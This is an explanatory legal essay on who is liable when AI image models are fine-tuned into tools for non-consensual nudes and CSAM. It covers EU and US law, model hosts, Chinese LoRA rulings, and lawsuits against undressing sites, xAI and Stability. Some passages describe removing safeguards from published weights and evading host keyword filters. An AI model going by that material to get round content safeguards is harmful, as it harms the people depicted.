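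The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes such software and a company builds it into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in the volunteer's code while the volunteer is not. The exclusion probably protects the hobbyist if he shares his file for free. It is less certain to protect a company that publishes free weights to attract customers to a paid service, because supplying a free product can still be a commercial activity.

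The woman would face two further difficulties. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not an invasion of privacy alone, so humiliation would count only if it had made her ill. She would also have to show that an app that did what its customer asked was defective. The new ban on non-consensual intimate images should help her show this, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires.

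She would have better access to evidence than in an ordinary negligence claim. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose documents in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, after a correction, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, not after 9 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting it into national law. Twelve more countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Until a country adopts its law, an injured person there will usually have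 to rely on older rules in a claim against a private company.

The old regime still applies to products on the market before the starting date, including every image model published so far. If someone substantially modifies one of these models and releases the derivative after that date, the new regime should apply to the derivative, so for some years the fine-tuner may face stricter rules than the developer of the base model.

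### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

The EU rules leave most small modifiers with few duties, and researchers disagree about whether that is a gap. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that anyone who fine-tunes another company's foundation model or builds tools around it can make the model more dangerous by improving its abilities or removing its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. That undermines rules that apply only to the original developer.

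They set out three options for governments:

- **Regulate modifiers directly.** Some or all of them would have to test the altered model for dangerous abilities or report incidents. The difficulty is that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and many lack enough information about the original model to assess what they have done.
- **Regulate the original developers.** They would have to build in safeguards against harmful modification or restrict what others can change. This involves far fewer companies, but they cannot predict every modification and might become too restrictive.
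- **Add no new regulation.** Governments would clarify how tort law applies to modifiers or issue voluntary guidance. This is the least burdensome option and may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues want voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification. They would add direct duties for modifiers later, and only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their position significantly qualifies the control-based view, even though they take modifiers seriously. Their proposals also do not cover companies that use a model without changing it, such as an app company that simply ran the hobbyist's merged model.

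The law professor Philipp Hacker, with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that regulators should focus on high-risk uses rather than on the pre-trained model, and that companies along the chain should have to share information with each other. His later paper with Matthias Holweg, *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), proposes a test for substantial modifications that combines a compute threshold with a review of whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. It also proposes aligning the EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive, so that a modifier who becomes a provider under the Act becomes a manufacturer under the Directive.

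The review of consequences would catch a LoRA made for fake nudes, which a compute threshold alone would miss. It would also create more uncertainty, because even a hobbyist who trains a watercolour style would have to think about what could go wrong. That seems a small burden for a harmless style and a reasonable one for a model of a real person. Aligning the regimes is riskier, because if regulators set the line high to spare small businesses from paperwork, it would also spare them from paying people they injure.

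### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

American law has no equivalent of Article 25, but two measures explicitly mention those who modify an AI. One is California's Assembly Bill 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy for the harm. They can still present evidence about the comparative fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

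A California jury would use comparative fault to divide responsibility according to control. Suppose a jury awards the woman $200,000 for distress and assigns 60% of the fault to the customer, 25% to the app company, 10% to the hobbyist and 5% to the base developer. Under a rule that California voters approved in 1986, a careless defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress. If the developer is the only one with money, she receives $10,000 and goes without the other $190,000, even though the division may be fair among the defendants.

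The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would go further. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or unreasonably dangerous defects. The harms it covers include reputational injury and severe kinds of emotional distress, so the woman could sue under it without proving an illness. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others. A deployer who substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it would be liable as a developer.

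The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or use. Developers would escape strict liability only for harm that such a change alone had caused. An open-weight developer could rarely use this exception for fine-tuning in general, because it publishes weights so that people can fine-tune them. To use it for fake nudes, the developer would have to argue that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated them, and the second claim becomes harder to defend as more undressing apps appear.

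The bill also lets a deployer be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and the deployer can then try to recover the money. A US app company that builds on a foreign open-weight model would therefore take on the risk that nobody can sue the model's developer. The bill does not make a solvent developer liable in place of a missing app company or hobbyist, so a victim whose only solvent defendant is the developer still has to prove the developer's own fault.

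Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Peter Welch and Angus King added their names in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law on intimate images. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

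### Licences, disclaimers and indemnities

Companies in the chain try to settle responsibility among themselves by contract. A licence can ban certain uses, a disclaimer can state that the developer accepts no liability, and an indemnity can commit one party to covering another's losses. These terms can affect who finally pays, but the woman signed none of them, so they do not limit what she can claim.

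If a court orders the base developer to pay her $100,000 and the app company has promised to indemnify the developer, the developer pays her and then recovers the money from the app company. If the app company has gone bankrupt, she still gets her $100,000, but the developer bears the loss. A developer that releases its weights to thousands of strangers can put an indemnity in the licence, but it would be trying to enforce it against people like the hobbyist.

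The Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for the harms it covers, both in contracts between developers and deployers and in terms and conditions. Contracts can still allocate the final cost. For example, the directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waive its right to recover from that company.

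Orrick recommends that providers of commercial models require customers to report modifications, allow audits, supply documentation and reimburse fines that their breaches cause. These terms also give the provider information it would not otherwise have, so they help with safety as well as cost. They are poorly suited to open-weight models, because the AI Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties only if anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute them. A model whose licence requires audits and fees could lose the exemption.

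The Commission accepts safety terms that proportionately restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on fake nudes of real people should qualify. If the hobbyist breaches the ban, the developer gains a claim against him, but the woman gains only some evidence that he knew he was doing wrong.

### Modifiers whom nobody can find

The obvious objection to this view is that the people with the most control over the harm are often anonymous. Uploaders to Hugging Face can use pseudonyms and often don't name the model they modified. Moving responsibility from an identifiable company to a pseudonymous hobbyist may assign fault correctly, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find the hobbyist, and the hobbyist may be unable to pay even if found.

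EU law widens the gap by deliberately excluding many amateurs. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act also generally treats a model as being on the market only if a commercial activity is involved, and the Product Liability Directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. These exemptions make sense for someone who trains a model on pictures of their cat, but they also cover much of what the hobbyist did.

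Defenders can reply that amateurs rarely do large-scale harm alone. Someone who wants to sell thousands of fake nudes needs a website, a way to take payments and advertising, all of which make an app company easier to find than a hobbyist. This reply fails if the customer downloads the model and runs it at home, because the same private person is then both deployer and user, and under this view there is no business left to hold responsible.

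The developer could ask people to identify themselves before downloading. The Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable safety measure for an open-source model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly. Verification would let the developer trace the first person who downloaded the weights, but the hobbyist may have obtained his copy from someone else. The site where he uploaded the file is the party most likely to have an email address or login record for him.

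## The view that hosts should police the models they distribute

A host can delete the hobbyist's file in seconds, while the base developer cannot recall it and the hobbyist may be impossible to find. The host also sees the file's label and download count. On this view, a company with that much information and control should have to use both.

There are also far fewer hosts than fine-tuners or apps, so a regulator could check all the large ones. But a host neither made the model nor chose its purpose, and Hugging Face alone has more than three million models. Supporters therefore have to decide how much a host should do, from removing a model after a victim complains to checking models before publishing them.

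### Models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted models that imitate real people. They used the information that hosting sites publish about each model and, for ethical reasons, did not generate any pictures. On Civitai they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that it made realistic pictures of a named person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and four in five were LoRAs.

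They then labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux (the family that includes FLUX.1-dev) by hand, using each version's name and description. Of these, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face imitated identifiable people, about 96% of them women. In December 2024, models of real people made up 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs in their Civitai sample.

These figures count the models that could imitate someone, not the people who used them to make fake nudes. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but fewer than 130 "nude" or "nsfw". They had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

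All the "Celebrity" models came from just 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. Civitai could have removed many of the models by closing its most prolific accounts, without examining each file.

At the time, Hugging Face prohibited any content published without the consent of the people it represented. All 197 models probably broke that rule, but the site seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not models of them, so an uploader could comply by choosing clothed sample images. The rule did not affect the pictures people made after downloading the model.

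Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed for realistic pictures of minors. A later study of the wider market, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), searched eight sites with 99 keywords and used a language model to classify the results by their descriptions. It identified 23,947 image models advertised for a use that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters offered sexual or nude content, much of which adults can lawfully make, but 1,105 offered sexual content involving minors.

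Only 935 imitated real people, far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had found. The search method probably explains part of the difference, and Civitai had also changed its rules in the meantime.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai first tightened its rules in April 2025, when it banned some sexual fetishes and stopped paying creators for content showing real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card payment processor cut it off anyway, from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people, blaming payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure (404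 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

Payment companies thus achieved within weeks what Civitai's own policy on real people had not. But they are an unreliable substitute for a legal duty, because they objected to categories of adult content regardless of consent, and they have little leverage over a site that takes few card payments from the public.

The dispute also showed that Civitai sold visitors an on-site currency, Buzz, to spend on generating images, which made it a deployer as well as a host. Those sales could be the direct profit needed for vicarious liability. Tips to the makers of "Celebrity" models came to only about $1,500, but a court might look instead at what people paid Civitai to make pictures with those models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) cites a 2023 404 Media article reporting that Civitai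 also offered "bounties" for deepfakes of real people. Rewarding people for making such models would be much better evidence of inducement than storing them.

### Chinese rulings on LoRA platforms

Courts in China have ruled on sites where users trained and shared LoRAs, although the cases concerned cartoon characters. The first, covered in CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, involved Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users uploaded pictures of him to Shuimu's platform, trained a LoRA there and published it, which let other users generate their own Ultraman pictures. Shuimu argued that it had supplied no training data and qualified for the "safe harbour" protection that Chinese law gives online platforms.

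On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that Shuimu had not infringed copyright itself and did not necessarily have to check users' uploads in advance. The company would be liable for helping users infringe only if it was at fault, and the court found that it was. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) explains the court's reasoning on fault.

The court reasoned that Shuimu should have understood what people were doing with its models, because it adapted open-source models for its customers, charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. It also considered the infringement obvious, because Ultraman is famous and his picture appeared on the site's homepage and on the LoRA's cover. An ordinary image model's output is hard to predict, but this LoRA reproduced the character reliably, and anyone could reuse it. Shuimu's terms stated that it would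 not review uploads. It began blocking Ultraman content and checking for infringement only after the lawsuit, which convinced the court that it could have done so earlier.

Shuimu had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, a tenth of what the claimant sought. According to Hogan Lovells, a higher court upheld the judgment that December and rejected a further claim of unfair competition.

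In a similar case on 3 November 2025, Shanghai's Jinshan District People's Court held a user liable but not the platform. The user, Li, had trained LoRAs on images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published the models. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The case summary, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, credits the platform with warning users, handling complaints, promptly removing the models, updating its screening and forwarding the owner's notices. A higher court upheld the outcome in 2026, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026).

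Together the cases make a host's duties fairly clear. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) adds that a platform that profits must take more care, and lists keyword filters and blocked prompts among the reasonable measures. This is a negligence test, whereas under Cox even actual knowledge is not enough for contributory copyright infringement in the United States. Shuimu might still have lost there, because recommending Ultraman models on its homepage and rewarding uploaders looks much like encouragement.

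The test would work less well for the woman. A moderator will recognise Ultraman but not her, so the file might not appear to depict anyone in particular until she complains. The host would have less excuse if the page shows nude samples or her full name. The damages in these cases are also too small to change a large platform's behaviour by themselves.

### EVOX v. Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt

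On 2 July 2026, EVOX Productions sued the model host Hugging Face, along with Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt, in federal court in California. EVOX photographs cars and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites. It alleges in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) that Stable Diffusion's training data included at least 103,957 of its photographs.

EVOX names Hugging Face in three of its five counts. One is against Hugging Face alone and concerns a dataset it hosts, not a model. The dataset, "Stanford Cars", has 8,144 pictures, of which EVOX says 225 are its own. In another count, EVOX accuses all the defendants of contributory infringement, in Hugging Face's case for distributing Stable Diffusion, other image generators and the dataset. In the third, it accuses them all of removing copyright information from the photographs. The other two counts, about training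 and the pictures that the models generate, do not name Hugging Face.

The dataset count is the most conventional because the files are copies of the photographs, though Hugging Face could answer that users uploaded them. The contributory count is weaker. EVOX says that Hugging Face made a "material contribution" and was reckless, the language of the test that Cox had replaced three months earlier. Its evidence of encouragement includes a 2022 post in which the site was "looking forward" to Stable Diffusion's release, but enthusiasm about a general image model is very different from urging people to copy car photographs.

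On 12 October Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability argued that its training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the contributory claim fails under Cox. Runway and DeviantArt added that they had not trained the model. Hugging Face did not join these motions. The hearing is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

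### Legal protections for a US host

A host can invoke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's safe harbour against copyright claims. To qualify, it must act against repeat infringers, remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it, and register an agent to receive complaints. It must also not profit directly from infringement that it can control. EVOX alleges that Hugging Face first registered an agent on 17 April 2025, after people had downloaded the car dataset more than 5,000 times. If so, the safe harbour would not cover those earlier downloads.

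The Act protects the storage of users' "material", a word broad enough to include model weights. It is less clear what a copyright owner could properly report. If weights are not a copy of the training pictures, as the English judge held in Getty, the file may not infringe anything, in which case the host hardly needs the safe harbour.

Cox has made it less necessary anyway. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit by Lee, a music copyright owner without a lawyer. eBay apparently removed the karaoke machines he reported, but he wanted it to stop sellers from listing them again. In July 2026 a federal court in California held that knowingly leaving listings up neither induced infringement nor amounted to providing a service tailored to it. In August the court dismissed his claim against YouTube on similar grounds. Grecco had pointed toward liability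 for ignoring notices, but the website in that case had allegedly done nothing at all.

The court also rejected Lee's vicarious liability claim against eBay, because the power to remove a listing did not prove a practical ability to stop the sellers. A model-sharing site would cite this ruling to argue against the broader view of control that most courts take, but it is a weak precedent because Lee argued the case without a lawyer.

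The woman's claims for invasion of privacy, defamation or negligence fall outside the copyright safe harbour, so the host would turn to Section 230, the federal shield for websites that publish users' posts. It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers model files. The host would say that a LoRA is a file of numbers uploaded by a user, like a video. The woman would reply that she objects to what the file does, as she might object to a dangerous product. Her argument is stronger if the site trained the LoRA with its own tools, and stronger still if the site generated the picture, because the host then helped create what harmed her.

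Section 230 does not apply to federal crimes or to intellectual property claims. The intellectual property exception might help her if she sues under her right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their likeness. The Third Circuit appeals court has held that such a state-law claim can fall within the exception, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law.

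### What the Take It Down Act and European law require

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites built around users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The removal requirement took effect in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and victims cannot sue under it.

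If the hobbyist's page shows a nude sample picture of the woman, she can have it removed. The Act covers images, so it may not reach the LoRA itself. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, ask whether weights could count as images. American guidance on CSAM treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. A zip file meets that description because it always unpacks into the same picture, whereas weights hold general patterns from which a model can make many pictures. Researchers who tried to extract 350,000 of a model's most frequently repeated training images recovered only 109 near-copies.

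A small LoRA may memorise more, but that wouldn't help the woman, because the hobbyist's thirty photographs show her clothed. Searching for identical copies wouldn't catch new nudes made with the same file either.

Some laws deal with the tool itself. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create or supply a generator of intimate images, but the offence depends on what the generator is for, not just what it can do. Minnesota forbids owners of websites and other services from letting users digitally undress an identifiable person. It exempts services that require users to have substantial technical or artistic skill. A site that only offers downloads might rely on that exemption, but one with a "generate" button probably could not.

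The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. A host is not liable for content it does not know is illegal, provided it acts quickly once it finds out, and governments cannot require it to monitor everything. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an illegal activity, so it could cover a model file as well as a picture. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent strengthens the case for including model files, although a LoRA is only part of a system.

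All these removal duties depend on somebody identifying the content. The woman usually cannot tell from the picture which file produced it, and the file's name may not mention her. Mai and colleagues point out that some developers put hidden watermarks in generated images, but researchers disagree about whether these survive fine-tuning.

### Judging a file by its likely use

Opponents of requiring hosts to police models argue that no one can tell from a general-purpose file how people will use it. Kang and colleagues note that this makes models harder to moderate than posts or videos. Even a LoRA of a real woman has innocent uses, and it may become harmful only when someone combines it with another file, such as a general tool for editing parts of a picture.

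Testing the file is also difficult. A moderator could prompt the model for nudes of the woman, but that would create new abusive images of her, and with a model of a child it could be a crime. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through the model and examines its internal responses without producing a picture. It has identified LoRAs specialised for CSAM. But it recognises categories of content, and detecting a model made to abuse one particular person remains unsolved. A false match could also cause an innocent artist to lose their work.

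Many cases do not need such methods. Hawkins and colleagues found the "Celebrity" models through the site's own tag, and Wang, Xu and Lin relied on ordinary searches and published descriptions. A host could do the same. Uploaders would respond by using vaguer names, as some already do. Wang, Xu and Lin also found that some developers deliberately put sensitive words in their files' descriptions so that keyword filters on other sites will block anyone who copies and re-uploads the files.

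Hosts can partly avoid predicting how a model will be used by asking whether the person it depicts consented. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require proof of that consent. A moderator can check for a consent form far more easily than guess what strangers will do with a file. The requirement would burden satirists, fan artists and people who make harmless models of public figures, and the host would still have to recognise that a file depicts a real person. Civitai's 2025 ban went further by excluding all models of real people. Despite the burden, that restriction seems reasonable for a site where so many of the models imitated women who had apparently never been asked.

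### Removed models that reappear

After Civitai announced its ban, users organised on Discord, downloaded more than 5,000 of the affected models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models violated Hugging Face's rules too, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the site took nearly five months to remove some of them, despite repeated requests.

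Other evidence suggests this is common. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the forum 4chan, found that the original host had deleted 63% of one group of models at least once, but people could still download them through other links. It concludes that hosts should focus on preventing publication because deletion comes too late. In *Monet*, about 12% of the models were still available after their original sites had banned them. Many were listed on CivArchive, which publishes no content policy and links to files stored elsewhere. Wang, Xu and Lin saw a rush of models to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

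These studies counted only the banned models that were still available, so they cannot show how many disappeared for good or how many people gave up looking. Some customers may not bother to search an obscure archive, and app companies may prefer a supplier that won't disappear. But a single remaining copy may be enough to harm a victim.

Hosts also spread some models themselves. Wang, Xu and Lin found that 40.76% of the models had copies on other sites because the sites mirror one another's collections. Before copying a model, a host could check whether the original site has banned it, without judging the file's content. Hosts could also share digital fingerprints of banned files, as social networks do for known abusive images, and refuse exact copies. Changing the file slightly would defeat a simple fingerprint, and Mai and colleagues consider the methods for recognising altered models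 too immature to rely on. A site like CivArchive would have no reason to take part unless the law required it, and lawmakers would then have to decide whether linking to a file counts as hosting it.

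## Test case: Stable Diffusion and undressing apps

Two American lawsuits over fake nudes targeted different links in the chain. In 2024 San Francisco sued the businesses that run undressing sites, but not the makers of the image models those sites use. In 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued one AI company, and later a second, but not the app that allegedly made the pictures of them. Courts have tested very little of the evidence in either case, so most of the factual claims remain allegations.

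### San Francisco's suit against the operators

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued in August 2024 on behalf of the people of California. According to his *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, the defendants ran 16 sites that together had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Visitors uploaded a photograph of a clothed woman and got back a realistic fake nude. The sites usually offered a free sample and then charged for more. Chiu alleged that several operators also failed to use available technology to detect photographs of children.

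He alleged that the sites put a simple interface on open-source image models that people had fine-tuned to make pornography. He added that earlier releases and their pornographic derivatives stay in circulation even after a developer builds safeguards into a new release. But he did not sue the developers, and he described their models as "adapted and misused" by others.

Chiu sued under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices and so lets a public lawyer enforce other statutes against a business. He relied on four laws against making or sharing intimate images without consent, alleging that the operators had either broken these laws themselves or aided and abetted customers who did. The second allegation is a fallback in case a court decides that the customer, not the site, makes and shares the picture.

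The evidence of intent came from the sites' own advertising. Several sites offered to let visitors "see anyone naked", and one was advertised as a quicker way to get nudes of a woman than dating her. Most operators told users to obtain consent, but Chiu alleged that none of them checked whether users had done so.

Finding the operators was harder than proving what they did. Chiu sued five of the eleven under placeholder names because he didn't know who they were, and by his figures their sites accounted for about 115 million visits, more than half the total. Others had addresses in Estonia and Britain. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, filed in March 2025, added four individuals. In Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said his office had served eight defendants and was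 still trying to serve another. Two had settled, and he expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more.

The first settlement came in June 2025. Briver, a New Mexico company with two of the sites, accepted a permanent ban on running any site that makes such pictures and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The penalty went to the city rather than to the women in the pictures, and came to less than two cents for each of the roughly 5.5 million visits Briver's sites had in the first half of 2024. Because the company agreed to the judgment, no judge or jury had to decide whether Chiu's account was right.

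Ten sites had gone offline by then, and Chiu later told Indicator that 11 of the original ones had closed, at least in California. According to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), internet intermediaries helped with the closures, and legal experts warned that the suit could lead to wider First Amendment disputes over free speech. Defendants who settle or never appear don't raise those arguments, so the next court would learn little about them from the expected default judgments.

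### The Tennessee teenagers' claims against xAI

The class action against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began on 16 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and took the name SpaceXAI in July. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, gives their account.

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned one of the teenagers that someone she knew had made sexual pictures and a video of her. He had made them from ordinary photographs, including what looked like her yearbook portrait. She then found an online folder with pictures of at least 18 other girls, many of them from her school. Police arrested him later that month. The plaintiffs say he also traded the files with strangers in group chats.

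According to the complaint, he made the pictures with a phone app that relied on Grok, not with Grok directly, and the police told one girl's mother that the technology behind the app was xAI's. The plaintiffs alleged "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove, that the app had bought access from xAI and that every picture came from xAI's servers. They reasoned that a company with a proprietary model keeps it on its own machines so that customers can't copy it. They also cited xAI's announcement of a paid service that would let other companies' apps use its image generator. That is weak evidence about this app, because xAI announced the service on 28 January 2026, about a month after the arrest.

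The complaint has 13 counts. Three rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of crimes involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM) sue for damages. In these, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing the pictures. In a fourth, they accuse it of benefiting from a sex trafficking venture. Most of the others are state-law claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which is unreasonable harm to the community at large.

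The counts under Masha's Law allege direct liability. The plaintiffs say xAI's servers made the pictures, stored them and sent them to the app, so xAI committed the wrong itself and the app was a "middleman". If they are right, they don't have to meet the secondary-liability tests that protected Cox. They still have to prove that xAI acted knowingly, and a company that processes millions of requests automatically will answer that it did not know about these.

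The plaintiffs reply that an image model able to make sexual pictures of adults can't be stopped from making them of children, since it has learned what both look like, and that xAI's competitors therefore block all sexual pictures. They say xAI did the opposite and advertised a "spicy" mode. They cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. If they are right about the technology, xAI knew that some abuse was practically certain. But knowing this in general may not amount to knowingly producing a particular picture, and the plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that Grok was instructed not to create CSAM.

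Under Masha's Law, a successful victim can choose $150,000 in damages instead of proving her actual loss. The plaintiffs estimate that the class has at least thousands of members. If 2,000 of them succeeded, they would be entitled to $300 million in total.

### The amendment that added Stability AI

On 14 July 2026 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint. The NPR report *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes two new plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, who allege that adults used Grok on childhood photographs of them. The Wyoming woman says that xAI sent the authorities only one report about her case, without the generated pictures or the internet address of the person making them, and did not respond when investigators asked for the address. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

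The amendment also added Stability AI as a defendant on behalf of the three Tennessee teenagers. The plaintiffs now allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March they made almost the same allegation about Grok. Both could be true, since one app can offer several models, but the change shows how little the plaintiffs may know about an app's suppliers when they sue. Proving which model made a picture can also be difficult.

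Lieff Cabraser (2026) describes two proposed nationwide classes, with matching groups for Tennessee. The class against xAI covers people whose childhood photographs were used in Grok to make sexual content. The class against Stability covers people whose photographs were used in apps built on Stability's models. The claims are production of CSAM, benefiting from trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs want money and better safeguards.

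The plaintiffs' case against Stability concerns two decisions. First, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026), the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights although it knew that the training data included CSAM. A 2023 Stanford study found such material in the dataset behind the early models. Second, Stability strengthened the safeguards in version 2.0 and then weakened them again because users complained. The plaintiffs' lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead.

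Stability told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety was not a top priority. It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. This general defence leaves open whether the app used Stability's models and why the company changed course after version 2.0.

No court has ruled on whether these claims are legally sound, as far as public reports show. The latest announcement listed by Lieff Cabraser (2026), dated 31 July, is about a television report on the case, not a ruling. A separate class action against xAI alone, with four other plaintiffs, has produced only procedural disputes, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms. xAI wanted him to move that case to Texas and pause it while related criminal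 proceedings continued.

Three of the four use X, the social network that Musk also owns, and in its request to move the case, xAI argues that they accepted terms requiring them to sue in northern Texas. Their lawyers reply that xAI hasn't shown that their clients agreed to those terms. Unlike the woman in the photograph, a victim who has an account with the deployer may have given up her choice of court.

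### Licensed access and published weights

If the app ran on Grok, as the plaintiffs first alleged, the photographs and requests passed through xAI's servers, and the company could have blocked the pictures or closed the app's account. xAI used some of this control in January 2026, when it limited image editing on X to paying subscribers within days of a public outcry. The plaintiffs object that this only ensured xAI would profit from the abuse. But a company that sells access through other businesses sees less than one that deals with users directly. It may know the app's account but not who is using the app, in which case it cannot cut off one user without cutting off the whole app.

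If the app ran a copy of Stability's weights, Stability had no such choice, because it never received the photographs and closing an account would have changed nothing. The March complaint lists 11 safeguards as industry standard. Before publishing the weights, a developer can filter training data, hire outsiders to attack the model, and train it on human feedback. Checking requests and finished pictures and reporting users to the authorities require control of the running service. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, as Stability did with version 1.0, but anyone who downloads them can remove it.

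The same five claims therefore have to do different work against the two companies.

| Claim | Company that licenses access | Company that has published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Producing CSAM | Its servers made the picture. The dispute is over what it knew. | It made no picture. The plaintiffs must persuade a court that publishing a model can amount to producing what others make with it. |
| Benefiting from trafficking | The app's fees are a benefit, but the plaintiffs must connect them to a trafficking venture. | The download may have earned nothing, so the benefit has to be something looser, such as popularity. |
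| Negligence and design defect | The plaintiffs can criticise everything from the training data to its response to complaints. | The plaintiffs can mainly criticise what it did before release. |
| Public nuisance | A court could order safeguards that apply to every customer at once. | An order could change future releases but not the copies people already have. |

Lieff Cabraser says the claim is about Stability's open-weight models. If the app had instead sent its requests to Stability's own servers, Stability would be in the first column.

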